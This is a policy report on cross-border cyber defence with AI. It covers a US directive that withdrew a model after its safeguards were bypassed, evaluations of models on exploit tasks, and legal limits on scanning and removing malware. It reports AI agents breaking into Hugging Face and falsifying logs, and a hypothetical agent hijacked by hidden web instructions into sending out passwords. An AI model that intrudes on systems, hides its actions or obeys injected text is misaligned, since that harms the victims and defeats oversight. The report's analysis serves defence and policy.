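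The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later tested weaker models and found that several could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding that the bypass was minor, but outsiders with the Amazon report could check its claim about the other models.

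### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Commerce cited two legal grounds for this letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce demand a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

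The second ground fits badly because the directive covered every foreign person, including security staff in allied countries. Both grounds also assume that letting somebody use a model counts as exporting it. When a hospital in Toronto sends a prompt to Fable 5, the model stays in the data centre where it runs, and only an answer crosses the border. Commerce said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Mayer Brown adds that Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department may not have that power yet.

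Commerce could reply that a model's answers can reveal the technology behind it. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this would be enough. Engineers can also reconstruct something like a program's source code from the finished program, yet the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt finished programs. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear.

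On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to strike the directive down. A foreign operator shouldn't rely too much on such a case, because courts can take far longer than 18 days to rule, and if they find that Commerce lacks the power, Congress can grant it.

### Depending on another country's permission

The June directive caused a new kind of failure for anyone planning a shared defence. Operators often guard against an outage by buying the same model through two cloud providers. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that this would not have helped, because the directive applied to the model's supplier, so every cloud lost the model at once.

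Average availability does not show whether countries lose the service at the same time. A service that is missing for 18 days still runs for 95 per cent of the year. If 20 countries each lost it for 18 days at random times, about one of them would be without it on a typical day, and the other 19 could help. In June, all 20 would have lost it on the same days.

The damage could easily have been worse. Both models were only three days old, so few operators can have built a defence around them, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Withdrawing a model that had monitored hospital networks for a year would be much more disruptive. The order in which access returned is also worrying, because American infrastructure came first and foreign institutions were still waiting for Mythos 5 in the summer.

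The French president said European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the directive was probably a response to a security problem and should not be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He may well be right about the motive, but an operator who loses the model needs the same backup whatever the motive.

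### What restriction keeps from attackers

Critics of the June directive have a good case. R Street, an American think tank, cites a security researcher who found that the Amazon team had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask, and who called the order an own goal. Sorting users by nationality was also a crude way to reduce risk. If Anthropic had been able to follow the order exactly, it would have cut off a Canadian hospital from Fable 5 without cutting off an American criminal.

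But the case for restricting the strongest models doesn't depend on this one order. The best evidence for it is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a model that anyone can download. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, gave Kimi K3 and other models 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, to turn into working attacks. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved full control on 20 of the 41 on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

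That gap is roughly what an attacker would gain by stealing one of the closed models or finding a universal jailbreak, a general way around its safeguards. Anthropic expects people to find universal jailbreaks eventually. When the government learned of a bypass in June, it could not be sure at first how far the bypass went, so some kind of pause was defensible. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the real fault was the lack of a standard process and proportionate remedies.

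Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scoring system for jailbreaks that could serve as a basis for such a process. It would score a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure, since much weaker models could do the same. A rule based on these scores could have led to a new classifier within days, with no shutdown. Someone other than the company that makes the model would need to do the scoring.

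Restricting access also gives defenders time to fix flaws, but that helps only if they use it. Maintainers have been patching the flaws Anthropic reports so slowly that a longer head start would mostly add to the list of known, unpatched flaws.

Open models limit how long restriction can work. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent overall on the V8 test, which gives credit for partial progress. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model a month earlier, scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and it succeeded at The Last Ones once in ten attempts, the first success by an open-weight model. If each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 22 attempts has a 90 per cent chance of getting through at least once. However, The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, while a real operator might notice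 the first few attempts.

The results are preliminary, because zero successes in 41 tasks is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7 per cent, and all 41 tasks concern a single piece of software. The results are still good evidence that in July 2026 restriction was keeping something valuable from attackers, and that a small, weakly defended utility was already at risk from attackers who lacked it.

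### What a fallback model has to do

The same assessment helps show what a defender could do with an open model after losing a closed one. A team that has to prove a browser flaw is exploitable would find Kimi K3 a poor substitute. Much everyday defence is easier, and Woodward and Rogoyski list sorting logs, writing detection rules, prioritising patches and reviewing code as work that doesn't need a frontier model.

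The one real example is hard to interpret. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used open-weight models when it fought off an attack by OpenAI's agents in July. The agents had already reached its production systems by then, and it isn't clear how much the open models contributed.

This suggests choosing the model for each part of a shared defence by how much harm an interruption would do. A search for flaws can stop for 18 days and then resume, so it can use the strongest model available, even one that a foreign government might withdraw. Detecting and containing intruders can't stop for that long, so those functions should run on a model that the operators or their government can keep running themselves, even if it is somewhat weaker.

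### Guarantees, local copies and pooled capacity

The easiest remedy is a guarantee of access. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that dependent countries negotiate for published criteria, consultation before any restriction, exemptions for allies, and remedies if access fails. A list of defenders agreed in advance would have been especially useful in June, when Anthropic shut everyone out because it couldn't tell who was foreign, and Commerce took two weeks to name the first exempt organisations. If the supplier had checked those organisations and the government had approved them in advance, they could have kept working from the first evening.

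A government that guarantees access can break its guarantee. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS signals less accurate for years, and after it stopped, it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. A guarantee helps in the ordinary case, in which officials act in haste and forget about foreign hospitals, but it does not protect against a government that intends to cut off access.

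That requires a model that runs on the country's own computers, such as a stored copy of an open-weight model. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its developer recommends running it on groups of at least 64 AI chips. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 such chips at $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 a chip. A group of 64 would therefore cost about $2 million to $3 million before staff, power and spares. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national service for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

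Stored models have other drawbacks. The best open models in mid-2026 were Chinese, and a government may not want one inspecting its power grid, even on its own machines. In July there were reports that the US government was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, and the Chinese government could decide to keep later generations private. Neither decision would erase a copy that a utility already holds, but the copy would fall further behind newer models every month. The utility also has to connect the copy to its logs and practise switching to it before it can serve as a fallback.

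Small countries can reduce the cost by sharing chips. Suppose ten countries each need one group of 64 chips and one spare group, or 20 groups in all. If they share and keep two spare groups, they need only 12, a saving of 40 per cent. The saving is smaller if all ten want extra capacity at once, as they would on the day a serious new flaw appears. They would also depend on whichever country hosts the machines, so they should agree in advance who gets priority and whether the host may refuse anyone.

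Techzine reports that the European Commission and ENISA are working on a blueprint for structured access to advanced models, with a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. The platform would let European experts judge models for themselves, but it wouldn't give them a model they control. The EU also hopes to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including four or five centres with about 100,000 chips each. These centres could run open models on a large scale, though the EU will still have to import the chips.

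Some governments want to go further and train their own frontier models, the most ambitious form of what they call sovereign AI. Woodward and Rogoyski consider this unrealistic for countries that start with little or no capability. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI, and a single large training run could cost more than $1 billion by 2027. One frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much power as Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which draws about 5 megawatts. A determined country could train a model close to last year's best, because the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. But this would be expensive, and most countries can already download a model of that quality.

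## Obtaining legal authority to act and share warnings across borders

A defender may have a capable model and a clear view of an intruder but lack the legal authority to act, because the machines involved usually belong to other people, often in other countries. The more an action interferes with those machines, the more authority the defender needs.

| Action | Consent or authority needed | Main legal obstacle |
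|---|---|---|
| Receiving data | The sender's right to disclose it and a lawful reason to hold it | Data protection |
| Scanning | Often none for reading public information; the owner's consent for testing a flaw | Unauthorised-access law |
| Warning | Usually none, but the defender has to find the owner | Secrecy and liability |
| Blocking | Control of the network that does the blocking | Contracts and competition law |
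| Changing a foreign machine | The owner's consent, or an order from the authorities where the machine is | Unauthorised-access law and state sovereignty |

### Receiving data

A Spanish hospital that sends its security logs abroad may disclose the names of its staff, the hours they worked and the internet addresses they used. All of this can be personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The regulation accepts network security as a reason to process such data, but only as far as necessary. A transfer outside the EU also needs its own legal basis, such as contract terms that the European Commission has approved. The hospital can avoid most of the difficulty by sending only the attacker's address and a digital fingerprint of the malicious file. Complying is much harder if the defence needs raw logs to spot unusual behaviour.

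In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack with each other or with the government. They must first remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. The Act also exempts this sharing from competition law. For example, two power companies may tell each other that intruders are exploiting a supplier's gateway, but the exemption doesn't cover an agreement to stop buying from that supplier. In Europe, sharing arrangements must comply with ordinary competition rules.

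Congress has let the 2015 Act lapse twice, during the shutdown of autumn 2025 and again in early 2026 (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). The current extension ends on 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on free speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

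If the Act lapses, companies lose the protection that persuades their lawyers to allow sharing, though sharing doesn't become illegal. Industry associations told House leaders in July that the administration considers the Gold Eagle clearinghouse "fundamentally at risk" without the Act. Lawyers can't review each warning in an automated system that exchanges thousands an hour, so the system's members should agree beforehand what they will keep sharing if the Act expires.

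### Scanning

Software can learn a lot about an internet-facing machine by connecting to it and reading the reply, which may include the version number of a remote-access program. Prosecutors rarely object to this, although some laws, such as Britain's Computer Misuse Act, are broad enough to worry researchers. Trying a default password, or running an exploit to confirm a flaw, usually counts as unauthorised access even if the defender means well and breaks nothing.

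NIS2, the EU's main cyber security directive for critical sectors, lets national response teams scan the publicly accessible systems of the operators it covers, as long as the scans are non-intrusive and don't disrupt services. Operators can also request a scan. Since 2023, Belgium has gone further and let well-meaning researchers look for flaws without the owner's prior consent, on conditions that include reporting promptly and doing no more than necessary.

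These permissions apply only in the country that grants them. A Belgian researcher who tests a Kenyan hospital's systems needs the hospital's consent or a defence under Kenyan law. An AI agent instructed to confirm every flaw it finds could break the laws of dozens of countries in an afternoon. A shared scanner should therefore only read version numbers unless the system's owner has agreed to more.

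### Warning

A response team can generally email the owner of a vulnerable machine abroad without anyone's permission. Finding the owner is harder, because an internet address often identifies only the provider. Germany already requires telecoms companies to pass on warnings from its cyber security agency, the BSI, to affected customers. A bill published by the Bundestag would extend this duty to digital service providers.

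An operator covered by NIS2 must send its national authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. In the early warning, the operator must state whether the incident could affect other countries. If the incident affects other EU members, the authorities must inform them and ENISA. Reporting doesn't in itself increase the operator's liability, which removes one reason to withhold a report.

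These deadlines are too slow for automated attacks. In AISI's Zero Energy test, the strongest model's median successful run took 15.4 hours, so a similar intruder could finish before the first report was due. The 24-hour deadline for that report also starts only once the operator notices the incident. NIS2 leaves out most small organisations and gives countries outside the EU no right to a warning, and many member states were late in writing it into national law. Members of a shared defence need their own agreement to send technical warnings within minutes and file the legal reports afterwards.

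### Blocking

An operator can refuse traffic on its own network without asking a foreign government, even if a foreign company loses business as a result. Internet providers have somewhat less freedom. In the EU they may block traffic to protect network security, but only for as long as necessary.

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies run defensive measures on their own systems and on those of others who consent in writing. It excludes measures that break into or substantially harm anyone else's systems. The Act protects companies from lawsuits over monitoring and sharing threat information, but not over blocking, so a provider that cuts off a clinic by mistake may still owe the clinic damages.

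Shared blocklists also raise a competition problem. If most networks in a country follow one list, a hosting company that appears on it can lose nearly all its traffic at once, and may accuse its rivals of organising a boycott. That accusation is harder to sustain if the list has published criteria and a fast appeals process, and each network decides for itself whether to block.

### PlugX: asking each country

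Removing malware from somebody else's computer is the most intrusive of these actions, and the PlugX case is the best example of doing it with permission. PlugX is a spying tool that hackers linked to China have used for more than 15 years. Around 2020, the group Mustang Panda built a version that spread through USB flash drives. In *Unplugging PlugX*, Aimé and Meslay (2024) describe how their company, the French security firm Sekoia, paid $7 in September 2023 to take over the internet address of one of the USB version's command servers. Over the next six months, more than 2.5 million addresses in over 170 countries contacted the server, with 90,000 to 100,000 doing so on a typical day.

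Conficker accepted only code with its author's cryptographic signature. PlugX made no such check, so whoever held the address could send commands to the infected machines. The researchers found two ways to remove the malware. A single reply would make it delete itself from a computer, but not from any flash drive. A series of six replies could install a cleaning program that also disinfected a flash drive if one was plugged in. Aimé and Meslay considered the second method very intrusive because it rearranged folders and deleted files that the malware had collected.

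Sekoia could have sent the delete command to infected computers worldwide, but that would have meant altering strangers' computers without permission, which unauthorised-access laws forbid. So it offered each country "sovereign disinfection". A country's authorities could log in to a portal, see the infections in their country and choose which networks to clean. The server then sent the command only to addresses on those networks. French judicial authorities launched the operation on 18 July 2024 with Europol's help, according to The Hacker News (2024).

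Countries became less willing as the action became more intrusive. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data on infected networks, 22 showed interest in cleaning them, and 10 went ahead. Those 10 were about 6 per cent of the countries with infections. The campaign sent 59,475 cleaning messages to 5,539 addresses. In a December 2024 update to its report, quoted by The Hacker News, Sekoia said that the countries requesting disinfection were not the most infected, and that some had selected only particular networks or addresses.

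French police had access to the server, but the FBI needed legal authority to use it on American machines. It relied on a rule that lets one judge authorise remote searches when hackers have damaged computers in five or more judicial districts. The Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* describes how the server requested each infected machine's internet address and sent the delete command only to machines in the United States. The FBI had tested the command to ensure it left legitimate files alone. Internet providers were to notify owners afterwards, because early publicity could have prompted the hackers to change the malware.

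Each warrant lasted 14 days, so the FBI had to keep going back to court. It obtained nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025 and removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. At least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but one machine can use many addresses, so these figures don't show what share of the infected machines the FBI cleaned.

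IP addresses can also give the wrong location. If an employee in Toronto connects through her company's Chicago office, her computer appears to be in the United States. An operation that sorts machines by address will probably reach a few in countries that never agreed to it, so its organisers should decide beforehand whom to notify.

### Emotet: one command for everyone

Police removed the Emotet botnet in 2021 without giving each country a portal. Criminals had used Emotet to deliver ransomware and other malware, and an international operation took control of its servers that January. In *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means*, FBI agent Newman (2021) told a court that foreign police had replaced a file on a server outside the United States. Infected machines downloaded the new file as a routine update. The file changed the malware's encryption keys and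 directed the malware to police servers, which cut the machines off from the criminals.

The malware then uninstalled itself worldwide on 25 April, in an action led by Germany's federal police. Europol said it wasn't involved in this step, according to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*. The police had waited three months to collect evidence and let owners clean their systems properly, which was sensible because uninstalling Emotet didn't remove other malware that had arrived through it.

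The FBI sought a warrant for the American machines "out of an abundance of caution", in case a court decided that it and the foreign police were running a joint venture. Newman's statement covers the redirection but doesn't mention the later removal. *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021), from WaterISAC, the American water sector's threat-sharing body, said it was unclear whether the removal had included machines in the United States. It also put the number of affected systems at roughly one million, while the German police counted more than 50,000 redirected to their servers. The police figure is probably better because their own servers logged the connections.

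A single command avoids the problem of countries that never reply, but it doesn't guarantee coverage. By 19 February, only about 2,000 American computers had received the police file, although over 45,000 appeared to be infected. To receive it, a machine had to be switched on and contact the right server. The method also sets an awkward precedent. If German police may run code on a computer in Brazil because it is helpful, another government can make the same claim about code that Brazilians would object to.

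The PlugX approach is the better model for a shared defence, but its requests came too late. States could decide in advance which cleaning commands they will accept, who can approve them and how soon they must be told about each use. Twelve countries showed interest in cleaning up PlugX but didn't go through with it. Some of them might have taken part if their officials had already settled the legal questions.

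### Whether sovereignty forbids harmless intrusions

Governments broadly agree that they are sovereign over the computers on their territory, but they disagree about whether a state breaks international law simply by entering a foreign machine. Britain has argued since 2018 that it doesn't. It treats sovereignty as a principle that underlies other rules, and considers an operation unlawful only if it breaks one of those rules, such as the ban on coercing another state in its own affairs. France treats a state's unauthorised intrusion into French systems as a breach of sovereignty in itself. The African Union took a similarly strict position in 2024. Germany accepts that sovereignty is a binding rule but excludes operations with negligible effects, which fits its handling of Emotet.

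The dispute matters when a government wants to delete malware abroad with a command that harms nothing else. The British and German positions would probably allow this, while the French and African ones would require consent.

Even on the British view, police face a further obstacle, because a state may not enforce its laws on another's territory without permission. The Permanent Court of International Justice set out this rule in the *Lotus* case in 1927. Lawyers can argue about whether deleting malware counts as law enforcement, but if the other state consents, the rule allows it either way.

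### When the host country does nothing

Sometimes an attack comes from a server in a country whose government won't act. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan accept this duty, known as due diligence, as binding in cyberspace. Other states, including Israel and New Zealand, have doubted that it is settled law there. UN members have endorsed a similar commitment, but only as a voluntary norm.

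The disagreement affects what a victim may do. A state wronged by another may respond with countermeasures, which are proportionate and otherwise unlawful steps meant to make the wrongdoer stop. Suppose criminals are attacking hospitals from a server in country B, whose government has ignored three detailed warnings. If due diligence is binding, B has broken an obligation, and the victim may be entitled to disable the server. If the duty is voluntary, B has done nothing unlawful unless the criminals work for it. The victim could then plead necessity, but only if the danger were grave and imminent and there were no other way to stop it.

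On either view, the duty depends on what the host government knew and could reasonably have done. It doesn't require B to monitor every machine or succeed in stopping the attack. A shared defence should therefore send governments specific warnings, with the server's address, the time and the evidence, rather than general complaints about cybercrime from their territory, which achieve very little. It should also keep proof of delivery.

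### The two cybercrime conventions

About 80 countries have joined the Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention, but China, India and Russia have not. Members must outlaw unauthorised access, preserve data quickly when another member asks, and run a 24-hour contact point. They must also let their investigators remove data from computers they search, but only on their own territory. For data held in another member country, the Convention lets investigators read whatever is public and obtain the rest with the voluntary consent of somebody who has the right to disclose it, but neither permission covers deleting malware.

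The UN General Assembly adopted a second treaty, the Convention against Cybercrime, in December 2024. More than 60 states signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, but it takes effect only 90 days after the fortieth ratification. Its main potential benefit for defenders is cooperation with countries that never joined the Budapest system. It doesn't authorise remote clean-up abroad, because its powers of search and removal apply on a state's own territory, and its article on sovereignty gives members no right to perform another state's official functions on that state's territory.

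Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other rights groups object mainly to the scope of the cooperation. States can ask each other for electronic evidence of any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if no computer was used to commit it. In some countries, that includes same-sex relations or criticising the government. The groups also complain that the safeguards depend heavily on each country's own law, and that security researchers have too little protection from prosecution. Supporters point out that a state may refuse a request if it has good grounds to think the aim is to punish somebody for their political opinions. But refusal is optional, so the suspect's protection depends on the government that receives the request.

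Sharing threat data carries a similar risk. Mustang Panda's targets included Chinese dissident groups, so a list of machines infected with PlugX could help somebody find the people the group spied on. A shared defence shouldn't send victims' addresses to every government that asks.

### American companies working for the government

On 12 August 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that lets private American companies break into foreign criminals' systems under government control. The memorandum, the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), covers both spying on those systems and disrupting or destroying them. The law firm Paul, Weiss' *White House Establishes Program to Allow Private Sector to Engage in Certain* links it to a national strategy from March that included a promise to "unleash the private sector".

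Under the memorandum, one director from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security run the programme and must approve every operation in writing, so companies have no general right to hack back. The directors can't approve anything likely to cause death or serious injury or to amount to a use of force. Companies must undergo vetting and sign a contract, and the government may require each company to post a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks the contract. If an operation exceeds its approved limits, the company must immediately stop and report it. The directors had 60 days, until 11 October, to write the detailed procedures.

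American unauthorised-access law exempts authorised investigations by law enforcement agencies, and the memorandum extends that exemption to companies by having them work under federal control. Foreign courts don't have to honour the exemption, so an American company that enters a server in Romania could still be breaking Romanian law. The published text requires the programme to respect American international obligations, but includes no explicit step for asking permission from the state where the server is. Its examples of overstepping all concern American people and machines, though a mistake could just as easily affect those in other countries.

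Another weakness is that officials must assume a foreign group isn't part of a government or wholly under its direction unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. This is risky with groups such as Mustang Panda, which the FBI believes the Chinese government pays for malware and intrusions. Officials could approve an operation against what they took for criminals and end up in a confrontation with a state.

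Written approval for each operation suits a campaign of several weeks against a gang's servers, but it is far too slow when an intruder is already inside a hospital network. *Fighting AI with AI* (Baldoni, 2026) proposes that governments authorise defenders in advance to take narrow, reversible actions on systems they control, such as revoking access or isolating a machine. Entering someone else's system abroad would still need a government decision. This division is sound because the owner's consent covers most of the urgent work.

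### Who answers for an automated action

An AI agent can't be sued or jailed, so responsibility has to fall on the people and organisations around it. Baldoni wants investigators to establish whether someone ordered the harmful action, the agent took it unexpectedly, the agent malfunctioned, or an outsider hijacked the agent. This matters most in criminal law, because unauthorised-access offences generally require a person who acted knowingly or intentionally. If a defensive agent follows a trail out of its own network and breaks into a supplier's server without anyone intending or expecting it, prosecutors may have no one to charge.

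Agents that read outside material are especially vulnerable to hijacking. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe an agent that, while gathering threat intelligence, finds a web page with hidden instructions to send passwords to an outside server. The attacker who wrote the page is clearly at fault but may be impossible to find. In that case, the victim will try to hold responsible whoever gave the agent access to the passwords.

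Civil claims don't usually depend on intention. An operator that let an untested agent disconnect machines may be negligent, and the supplier may have broken its contract, though software contracts often cap what a supplier has to pay. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective security agent shuts down a hospital ward and a patient is injured as a result, the patient can claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. The hospital can't use the directive to recover lost income, because only individuals can claim under it.

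Governments are less able to disown an automated action. International law holds a state responsible for what its own agencies do, even when they exceed their instructions, and for what companies do under its direction or control. An AI agent run by a police force or an approved company is best seen as their tool. If it damages a foreign hospital during an American operation, the hospital's government can take the matter up with the US government, regardless of what the company's contract allows.

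Shared systems make it harder to tell whose agent acted. Csernatoni and Pawlak cite an extreme case, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where about 17,000 people were behind more than 1.5 million agent accounts. They mention cryptographic identities for agents and auditable logs as possible remedies. For a shared defence, the log should record which agent acted, which model version it ran, what information it had, and which member had authorised that kind of action.

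Members should also agree in advance on how to compensate victims of mistakes. For example, an agent run by a joint team in one country might wrongly isolate a hospital's servers in another, at a cost of $400,000. If the hospital had approved automatic isolation, the team had set the alarm too sensitively, and the supplier's model had misclassified a routine backup as theft, lawyers could spend years dividing the blame. A common fund could pay the hospital within weeks and later recover the money from whoever had fallen short of the agreed standard of care.

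## Bringing in states and sectors that stay out

A legal agreement binds only the states and operators that accept it, but those outside can endanger members. Attackers often route their operations through countries with weak defences to avoid detection, as Just Security's *U.S. Withdrawal from International Cyber Organizations Weakens Global Cooperation Against Cyber Threats* points out. The best way to bring in a state or operator depends on why it stays out.

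### Five reasons for staying out

| Reason | Example | What might work |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of money or staff | A rural water company with one technician | A free service that somebody else installs and runs |
| Free riding | A network provider whose own customers never notice the forged packets it lets out | A legal duty, or a cost for staying out |
| Distrust of whoever runs the system | A hospital that won't send its logs to a foreign company | A share in control, and outside checks |
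| Profit from insecurity | A hosting company that rents servers to criminals | Disconnection, seizure or prosecution |
| Strategic rivalry | An intelligence agency that wants a way into a rival's power grid | Narrow deals on dangers both sides face |

Holdouts may not give their real reason for staying out, but organisers can test the stated reason with a small trial. Suppose 100 utilities say they can't afford to join. The organisers offer 20 of them a free service, including installation and staff, and 14 accept. Cost was probably the obstacle for about 70 of the 100. If three of the remaining six join once they can keep their logs on their own premises, distrust was holding those three back, and more money would not have helped.

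Persuasion also doesn't work on a holdout that profits from insecurity. In November 2008 two internet carriers cut off McColo, a Californian hosting company whose customers included the controllers of the Srizbi botnet. Worldwide spam fell by more than half almost at once, then recovered within months as the spammers found other hosts. Some governments profit too. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, and a subsidy for better security is unlikely to be worth as much.

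### Flaws that governments keep

An intelligence agency that discovers a software flaw can tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. A flaw may be the only way into a foreign ministry's network or a terrorist's phone. An AI system that found and repaired every flaw would end that access, so the states best at finding flaws have a reason to keep some secret.

The United States uses its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017, to decide whether to disclose security flaws or keep them secret. Agencies submit newly discovered flaws to a board that includes the intelligence agencies and civilian departments such as Treasury, Energy and Commerce. The board weighs the harm an attacker could do with a flaw against its value for spying, and each year it reviews the flaws it has kept. Flaws that an agency obtains under a confidentiality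 agreement can be excluded from the process. In the 2023 fiscal year the government disclosed 39 flaws, ten of which the board had considered in earlier years, but it didn't say how many it kept.

The National Security Agency reportedly exploited a Windows flaw for more than five years with a tool called EternalBlue, and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that the tool might have been stolen. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later, and in May the WannaCry worm used it to disrupt hospitals across England and over 200,000 computer systems worldwide. Slow patching was also partly to blame, because the patch had been available for two months.

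Others can also find the same flaw independently. The RAND Corporation's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 per cent of a stock of secret flaws each year. Other researchers have put the rate at 15 to 20 per cent. If a government keeps 20 flaws secret, the chance that an outsider finds at least one within a year is 69 per cent at the lowest rate and 99 per cent at the highest (1 − 0.943^20 and 1 − 0.8^20). AI searches probably raise the rate, which makes secrecy less valuable and more dangerous for everyone.

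China has a stricter rule. Since September 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its own product has had to report it to the industry ministry within 48 hours, often before a patch exists. Nobody may share undisclosed details abroad except with the product's manufacturer. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business after an Alibaba engineer reported Log4Shell, a very serious flaw, to the software's maintainers without promptly telling the ministry. In 2023 the Atlantic Council reported that the ministry passes these flaws on to bodies with ties to Chinese intelligence.

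A Chinese company therefore couldn't legally put an unrepaired flaw into an international pool, and other members would worry about how Beijing used the flaws it saw there. Chinese officials could raise the same concern about an American agency that contributes some flaws and keeps others to itself. A shared defence that includes rivals should start with finished patches and signs of attacks in progress, while those who find unrepaired flaws should report them directly to the manufacturer.

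### Whether governments will let protective AI act

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that trustworthy artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's) could protect the world even if somebody built it. According to an AI-generated abstract of *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022), good AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones because attack can be easier than defence, people wouldn't trust the good AGIs enough, and resources would be short. The good AGIs would also have to prevent anyone from creating bad ones.

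The abstract concludes that better cyber security, global coordination and social resilience are unlikely to be enough. It considers the three remaining options extreme and unlikely: forcibly preventing all AGI, relying on friendly AGIs that people can't correct, or building a huge defence after a catastrophe. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds that hostile AI can freely break laws that defensive AI has to obey. It favours several layers of defence and leaves open which side would win.

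What governments have allowed since 2022 supports Byrnes on the strongest powers and counts against him on the weaker ones:

| What the AI does | What governments have allowed |
|---|---|
| Search for flaws | Britain does it on government systems, and the United States set up a clearinghouse for the results |
| Contain intruders on the owner's own network | Routine on office computers, with much broader powers planned for Britain's Cyber Shield |
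| Change machines that belong to others | Only with separate approval, as with PlugX and the American programme of August 2026 |

Officials have good reasons for refusing to do more. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. After such an incident, a government would be reckless to let similar agents operate freely in foreign hospitals' systems.

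Byrnes's argument also concerns a harder problem than most operators face. A defence against AGI may have to stop every dangerous system, so a single country that refuses permission could defeat it. Finding flaws doesn't require every country's agreement, and neither does containing an intruder on a hospital's own network. Designers can build these parts of a defence with existing permissions, but they should assume that a plan to repair strangers' machines worldwide will not get permission in time.

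### How many countries a treaty can hold

Economist Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) examines why countries join treaties when they could benefit from others' efforts for free. One remedy for such free-riding is a minimum-participation clause, under which a treaty takes effect only when enough countries have joined.

Suppose 20 countries can each contribute to a common defence. Each contribution costs the contributing country 35 and gives all 20 countries, including itself, a benefit of 10. No country contributes alone, because it would spend 35 to gain 10. If all 20 contribute, each receives 200 and spends 35, for a net gain of 165. A clause under which the treaty takes effect only if all 20 join seems to solve the problem, since a country that stays out stops the treaty and loses the 165.

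Barrett objects that the others may not carry out this threat. If one country refuses, the remaining 19 can still gain 155 each by dropping the clause and going ahead. The holdout then gains 190 and contributes nothing, so a country that expects the others to go ahead will refuse. In this example the threat is believable only for a treaty with four members, who would gain 5 each while the other 16 countries contributed nothing. If one of the four left, the remaining three would lose 5 each by continuing, so they would stop.

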